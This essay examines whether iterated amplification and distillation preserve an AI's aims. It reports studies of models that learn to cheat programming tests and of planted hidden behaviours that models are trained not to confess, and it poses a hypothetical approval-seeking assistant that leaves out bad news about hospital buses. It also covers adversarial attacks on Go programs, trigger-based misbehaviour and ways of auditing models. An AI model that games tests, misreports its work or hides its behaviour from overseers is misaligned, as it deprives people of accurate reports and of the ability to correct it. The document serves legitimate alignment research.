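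They then filtered out the dishonest answers by sampling ten answers per problem and looking for an honest one, using a language model to find any remaining cheats, and checking many of the results by hand. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 examples that were left. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training, although every program it had trained on was honest. When they kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell.

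The reasoning in the examples explains at least part of this. The model mentioned the tests in about half of the examples, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It considered adding a condition to pass the incorrect test, then wrote the correct function. Training on this example rewards writing the correct function, but it also teaches the model to think about special cases when nobody has asked it to.

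Among other models, the examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, however, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Because the effect also occurs in models with a different starting point, it isn't purely subliminal.

Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, so they can't say how much of the harm the reasoning caused. They tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the effect explains why today's leading models cheat. They report that training on the honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on dishonest ones. A commenter called that comparison misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat in the prompt and so taught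 the model to cheat when told to.

Distillation nearly always involves a change of context like this one. An amplified system works under H's instructions and sees the copies' replies, while the distilled model gets only the question. Kutasov and colleagues used such a change to make good reasoning habitual, but in the programming experiment it made bad reasoning habitual. We can't distinguish the two cases by checking the final answers. We might by checking the reasoning, but only if the model writes it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

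A student can also learn its teacher's flaws by imitating it too closely. Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* using three models: one that stood for the truth, a teacher that learned imperfectly from it, and a student that learned from the teacher. They could then measure the student's distance from the truth as well as from its teacher, which is impossible when the truth is unknown. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually moved further from the truth. They called this *teacher hacking*, because the teacher is a proxy for the truth and the student optimizes for matching it past the point where doing so helps.

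Fresh answers from the teacher during training largely prevented the problem, and more varied data also helped. However, fresh answers take more compute and can't remove the teacher's consistent mistakes. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a method that collects the teacher's supervision once and reuses it, which takes about 22 GPU-hours instead of 36 to 48. According to the paper, reuse makes a teacher's errors persistent. The method reduces the damage by giving less weight to examples from which the student seems unlikely to learn anything useful. In iterated amplification, the incentive to reuse answers would be much stronger, because each new one takes H's time or many calls to the model.

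### The blind spot of superhuman Go programs

The loop can also leave a serious fault in place even with a perfect verifier. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines search and self-play much as AlphaGo Zero does. They trained other programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

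The attackers did not play Go well. Their most effective method, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it can no longer save the ring. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against. People can learn it and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

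Neither the search nor the results of finished games corrected the network's mistake here. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that threaten it. Finished games can reveal the mistake only if someone exploits it, and in self-play the opponent makes the same mistake. The rules of Go would have scored such a game correctly, but there were too few of these games for the network to learn from them. Distillation then trains each new network on a search that repeats the old network's mistake.

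KataGo's developers tried to fix the fault by training on games with the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that it persisted. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: adding hand-made positions to the training data, training attackers and defenders in alternation, and using a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because its programs are far stronger than any person on average and the game is narrow and adversarial by nature, which should make it one of the easiest places to make an AI system robust.

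## Does the preservation claim survive the transfer of power?

KataGo's blind spot is a failure of skill. The program is trying to win and misjudges a ring of stones. Iterated amplification has to prevent a different failure, in which a skilful model aims at the wrong thing. One might take the success of distillation in chess and Go as good news for the scheme, since it shows that a fast network can take over much of what a slow system has. A critic can use the same success against it:

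1. Distillation passes on most of the amplified system's optimization power.
2. The answers that the model trains on fit more than one aim.
3. The more powerful a model is, the more a small difference in aim can cost.
4. If a model lacks ability, the next round exposes this through failure. If it has the wrong aim, the next round may expose nothing.

If all four are true, a distilled model can pass every test of ability without giving us any evidence about its aim, and each successful round makes a mistake about that aim more harmful. The usual signs of success would look the same whether the aim was preserved or lost, though the argument doesn't show that distillation loses it.

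### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that distillation transfers much of a system's power. Networks that learned from search in Hex and chess kept much of its strength, but they did worst in rare positions where the usual move is wrong. The student's weakness offers limited reassurance, because the next round puts it inside a new amplified system, where H can recover some of the lost power by splitting a hard question among many copies.

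Any finite set of answers fits more than one aim, as the agents with the button and the lamp show. Varied questions rule out most of the alternatives, but a question rules out an aim only if that aim would lead to a different answer. No number of questions will rule out an aim that differs from H's only in matters that H and the copies overlook.

Aim and ability might still usually transfer together, so that seeing one would be some evidence of the other. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested something close to this. They told a model that was good at mathematics to prefer a certain animal, then trained student models on its answers to chat requests and olympiad problems, after filtering out answers that gave the preference away. Some students saw 16,000 answers once each, and others saw 1,000 answers 16 times each.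 The two groups did equally well at mathematics, so a mathematics test could not have distinguished them. But the students that saw 16,000 answers named the teacher's animal as their favourite 34% of the time, compared with only 2% for the others.

Other methods lowered both the preference and the accuracy. When the student reworded the teacher's answers before training on them, the preference fell to 5%, but accuracy fell from 77% to 53%. So the two are somewhat linked, but a change in the training schedule can break the link. Preferring an animal is also much simpler than having an aim, and Prasanna and colleagues don't know why repetition has this effect. They were looking for ways to stop a bad trait from passing to the student, but the same schedule would presumably stop a good one too.

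Whether power makes a small difference in aim harmful depends on what the highest-ranked options look like, as in best-of-n sampling with a flawed score. If H's approval equals real value plus a modest random error, a model that ranks plans by approval becomes more useful as it gets stronger. If the few plans H approves of most get that approval because their serious damage is hidden, a stronger model is more likely to find one of them. For tasks that people can't check, nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

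Christiano hopes corrigibility will avoid this problem, because people could still correct a corrigible model that had a slightly wrong idea of what they want. But distillation would then have to preserve corrigibility, and testing whether it does is no easier than testing whether it preserves the aim.

Errors of ability and errors of aim differ less sharply than the critic suggests. KataGo's error of ability survived many rounds of self-play because no opponent exploited it, and an error of aim can come to light if two copies give H conflicting reports. The remaining difference is that a model that seeks approval has an incentive to keep H from noticing what it left out, while nothing in KataGo works to conceal its blind spot.

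### The case for imitation

The argument that distillation preserves alignment is strongest when distillation means imitation. On this view, the model can't learn H's capabilities without also learning H's values, because a single loss trains both. H's choice between two transit plans, for example, depends on both cost estimates and values. A model that estimated costs as well as H but ranked plans only by speed would recommend the wrong plan, and training on H's choice would correct it.

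An imitator is also never rewarded for results. If it happens to mislead H, its loss goes up unless the amplified system would have done the same. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls a model *myopic* if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer HCH (the ideal limit of imitation) would give, and not by the output's consequences. A myopic model has no reason to deceive anyone. Hubinger adds that HCH consists entirely of people, so all the optimization should come from them, and we have some control over what they do.

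The copy doesn't have to be perfect either. If the amplified system is trustworthy and the distilled model is a slightly weaker version of it, a group of honest copies can still help H check the next model, even if they make a few more mistakes than the amplified system. Hubinger notes that if H and the copies inspect the model every time its target changes, the overseer is always at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. The model could still overtake its overseer by finding a more compact way to do the same work, but only between inspections.

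Subliminal learning gives this side another argument. Many aims may fit the teacher's answers, but if teacher and student began from the same weights, training moves the student towards the teacher even in respects that the answers don't show. One of the teachers that Prasanna and colleagues studied had learned to become much more peppy as a conversation went on, and to deny it. They trained students on its single replies, which can't show this escalation. When they pressed the students about hidden goals, more than 80% of the answers admitted to the habit, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. If a hidden quirk can pass to a student this way, an honest aim might too. A reader asked on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Prasanna and colleagues work, whether an aligned teacher could accidentally produce a misaligned student, and was told that this seemed "pretty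 unlikely".

This argument is weaker for iterated amplification than for ordinary distillation, because the teacher is H working with copies of the model, and H has no weights for the student to move towards. A shared starting point can only help pass on goals the copies already have. The student can learn what H adds, by rejecting a reply or asking a better question, only through the answers it is trained on.

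### Two assistants with the same record

Suppose H oversees a city's transit system and has trained two assistants, Goal and Approval. Both give the same answers as the amplified system on all ten million training questions. Goal chooses the answer it predicts will serve passengers the way H wants, while Approval chooses the answer it predicts H will like.

In the next round, H asks whether the new timetable is working. According to the records, the average wait has fallen by two minutes, but night buses to the hospital now come twenty minutes later than before, and few people have complained. Goal begins its report with the later hospital buses. Approval reports only the shorter average wait, which is accurate, and H is pleased.

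The critic can point out that nothing in the two training records distinguishes the assistants. In terms of probability,

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(record | Goal) / P(record | Approval)

and since both assistants were certain to produce the same record, the fraction equals 1. Ten million correct answers have left the odds where they were. And if H builds an answer on Approval's report, that answer becomes training data. The next model then learns to leave out the hospital by imitating its teacher faithfully, so that even perfect distillation would preserve the wrong aim.

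The defender will argue that to match all ten million answers, Approval must have learned to report bad news whenever the amplified system did. The copies in earlier rounds were honest, so they must often have told H unwelcome things that H would never have found alone, and those reports went into the training data. Each time an assistant left one out to gain approval, its loss would have risen. Approval could therefore depart from Goal only on a question that differs from all the training questions in some way it can recognize.

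I think the defender is right that training by imitation pushes against Approval, and the critic is right that it stops doing so once the record is perfect. They still disagree about which kind of model tends to come out of training when both would fit. Neither the chess results nor any other test on which the two assistants agree can settle this. The preservation claim is therefore still a reasonable hypothesis about imitation, but the transfer of power is not evidence for it.

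### When the model learns from ratings

If distillation uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation, training pushes the model in the opposite direction. Suppose that one question in 1,000 is like the timetable question, and that H would rate the honest report about the hospital 0.7 and the cheerful one 0.9. Under imitation, a model that gives the amplified system's honest report a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that question, or 0.0046 averaged over all questions, and training moves it towards honesty. Under reinforcement learning, the cheerful report earns 0.2 more reward on that question, or 0.0002 on average, and training moves the model towards cheerfulness. Both effects are small but persist throughout training. Reinforcement learning therefore favours Approval over Goal, because Goal earns slightly less reward whenever the two differ.

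Hubinger makes the same point about the limit of the process. Imitation leads towards a tree of only people. With ratings, people alternate in the tree with models that each maximize someone's approval, so a safety guarantee would have to cover those models too. Rating each answer by how close it is to what H would have said before seeing it recovers HCH, but gives up the main attraction of ratings, which is that people can recognize answers better than their own.

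The essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that when an overseer provides the feedback, exploiting the overseer becomes part of the training objective. An ordinary training algorithm will find the overseer's weaknesses by trial and error, even if the model doesn't plan to exploit them.

The overseer must know everything the model knows about how good an action is, which Christiano calls *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that being smarter than the model isn't enough. A student who copied a painting knows where it came from, but a far better painter judging it may not. Similarly, H and the copies could probably find the delayed hospital buses, but only if they thought to look. If they did, the cheerful report would get a low rating and the pressure would reverse again. So with ratings, the preservation claim fails unless the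 overseer is informed, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that for a model that has learned things its overseer never worked out.

### Searching for the worst case

When a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* asked how anyone could make distillation safe, the reply pointed to adversarial training, transparency and verification, three techniques that Christiano had collected. Each is meant to distinguish Goal from Approval without relying on ordinary questions.

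In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and the model then trains on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried this on a text generation task and gave people a tool to help them search for failures. Failures became about twice as hard to find, which is an improvement but far from a guarantee that the model will behave well. In Go, new adversaries beat every defence of this kind.

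Christiano illustrates the basic difficulty by supposing that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find a model's Nth failure. A year of searching would reach about the 24th, and a thousand years would add only ten more. A widely used model will encounter more situations than any adversary can try.

Some inputs are impossible to try at all. RSA-2048 is a published number of 617 digits whose factors nobody knows. A model could behave well until it sees those factors, and no adversary could produce the input that sets it off. Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where the amplified system estimates

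risk ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(unacceptable | α)

Here α is any description of an input, such as "contains the factors of RSA-2048". P(α) is the chance that the model will meet such an input in use, and the other probability is the chance that it would then do something unacceptable. An honest mistake counts as acceptable. If the overseer puts the chance of meeting the factors at 2% and the chance of bad behaviour in that case at 50%, the estimated risk is at least 1%. The model is then trained to lower this estimate as well as to do its task.

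The same essay works out how far good behaviour in training can reassure anyone. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably n times, will act m more times in situations of exactly the same kind, and could at the outset have had any failure rate with equal probability. The chance of at least one unacceptable act is then

m / ( n + m + 1 )

After a million good answers, the risk of a bad one is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses and 50% over the next million. If a model deliberately misbehaved at random, at a rate chosen to get through training and misbehave later, the risk would be nearly the same, m/(n + m), where n is the number of good answers in training and m is the number of later uses. So testing can limit the risk from even a hostile model, provided that the model can't tell training from use. Approval doesn't meet this condition if the model can recognize questions that nobody will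 check.

### Looking inside, and checking against the slow system

The overseer has to understand how a model works to estimate what it would do with an input that nobody can construct. Hubinger therefore calls transparency the core problem. Even if a safe and capable model exists, training still has to find one whose safety the overseer can confirm.

Christiano argues that detecting a wrong aim inside a model may be easier than it sounds, because training makes a model competent only at what it does during training. A model that pursues the wrong aim skilfully must use computation that also runs on ordinary training questions, where an overseer can look for it. Christiano imagines aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems. Tests would show only that the people solve the problems, but a look inside their heads might show that they work because they expect to die otherwise, and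 would stop at the first chance of escape.

In the studies of chess and Sokoban, researchers found some of the mechanisms used for planning, but they learned much less about what goals that planning would serve in other settings. Using such tools to correct a model is also risky, because developers who retrain whenever they see a bad thought may remove only the ones they can recognize. Christiano would treat even one potential catastrophe found with these tools as a near miss and a reason to rework the project.

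Verification would replace the search with a proof that no input leads to a catastrophe. Since nobody can write down what counts as a catastrophe, Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. A proof would then extend the slow model's reliability to the fast one, which is what the distillation premise requires. But existing verification methods assume that checking the specification takes little compute, and here every check would require running the slow model.

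H and the copies could save work by redoing only a random sample of the questions that the distilled model has already answered. If their answers disagree with the model's on one question in 1,000, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. The model can't behave better on the questions that H checks, because H chooses them afterwards. But a check on an irreversible action comes too late. And if H does the checking with copies of Approval, they will leave out the hospital too.

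Hubinger's version of the scheme avoids that last problem by having H inspect each new model with the help of an earlier one. If H finds a fault, H can search back through the saved versions, halving the range each time, and retrain from just before the fault appeared. With 1,000 saved versions, the search takes about ten inspections. This approach works only if the fault shows up before the model becomes good at hiding it. Training directly against the overseer's inspection could prevent deception from arising, but Hubinger warns that it could also produce a model that has merely learned to pass the inspection.

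### What auditors can find today

The best evidence on such inspections comes from models in which researchers planted faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

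The investigator's success depended heavily on whether the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it or from examples of it. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Distillation also teaches by example, so Approval would probably resemble the harder group.

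Tools for looking inside the models helped with some of the easier targets but never matched the best questioning tools. One of them, which pushed a model's activations towards honesty, made the results worse because models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads. *AuditBench* used a small investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by a little extra training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can also depend on the information it starts with.

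Distillation may help auditors. Prasanna and colleagues took the 14 *AuditBench* models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They used everyday chat to distill each one back into the model it was made from, then asked both versions about hidden behaviour. Under the most direct prompt, the originals confessed in 22% of their answers and the students, at their best point in training, in 65%. Some students' confession rates rose and then fell during training, perhaps because they learned the behaviour before they learned to hide it. An auditor who saw only three answers could identify at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the originals. Students of a teacher without a hidden behaviour rarely gave false confessions, although the rate reached 16.5% for two of the behaviours.

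H could use this method on Approval by distilling it into an earlier version of itself and questioning the result, but the method has clear limits. When the student was a smaller model with different starting weights, it confessed in only 18% of its answers. When the teachers had the stronger training against confession, their students confessed in 7%. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that those teachers were no longer very aware of their own behaviour. They also left out the models that had learned from examples, because such models rarely describe their habits even before they are trained not to confess. An assistant that had drifted into seeking approval might likewise be unaware of the habit and so have nothing to confess.

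### What a safe version would cost

All these repairs take time and computation, and a developer who skips them may get ahead. The commenter who had asked about safe distillation thought this would be decisive. The commenter gave a 5% chance that a company could build an aligned general AI by iterated amplification within twice the time it would need to build a general AI if it ignored safety, a 30% chance within ten times and a 60% chance within a hundred times. The commenter reasoned that a company free to use any network and any training method will probably find something much stronger than a company limited to methods that people can trust. The estimate covers only a narrow form of the scheme, in which distillation consists of supervised learning and whatever makes it safe.

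Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, similarly thought that someone who optimizes only for efficiency will usually get more of it than someone who must also optimize for safety. Dai wondered whether to defer to Christiano, who was more optimistic and had reasoned in more detail. In 2017, Christiano had given a probability of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents as good as the best of their kind. In the later discussion, Christiano also gave a probability of about 50% that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination". Dai asked what "fine" meant, since it could range from human survival to a nearly ideal future, and whether the figure included risks other than misalignment.

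One development since then favours Christiano's side. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, distilling what a model learned by reinforcement learning back into its base model costs far less than the original training. A developer could therefore afford to distil several times, inspect each result and discard the bad ones. Cheaper distillation doesn't reduce the time H must spend or the cost of running the amplified system, which are the expensive parts of iterated amplification.

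Christiano and Dai also disagreed about how much early research would reveal. Christiano argued for starting early because, if safe methods turn out to be very hard to build, finding this out sooner would give people a stronger reason to coordinate and more time to do it. Dai agreed with this reason but doubted that the research would give such a clear answer. If a safe method makes little progress, the problem may be too hard, but the approach may also be wrong or the attempt too early. Optimists can keep believing one of the last two explanations until it is too late to prepare.
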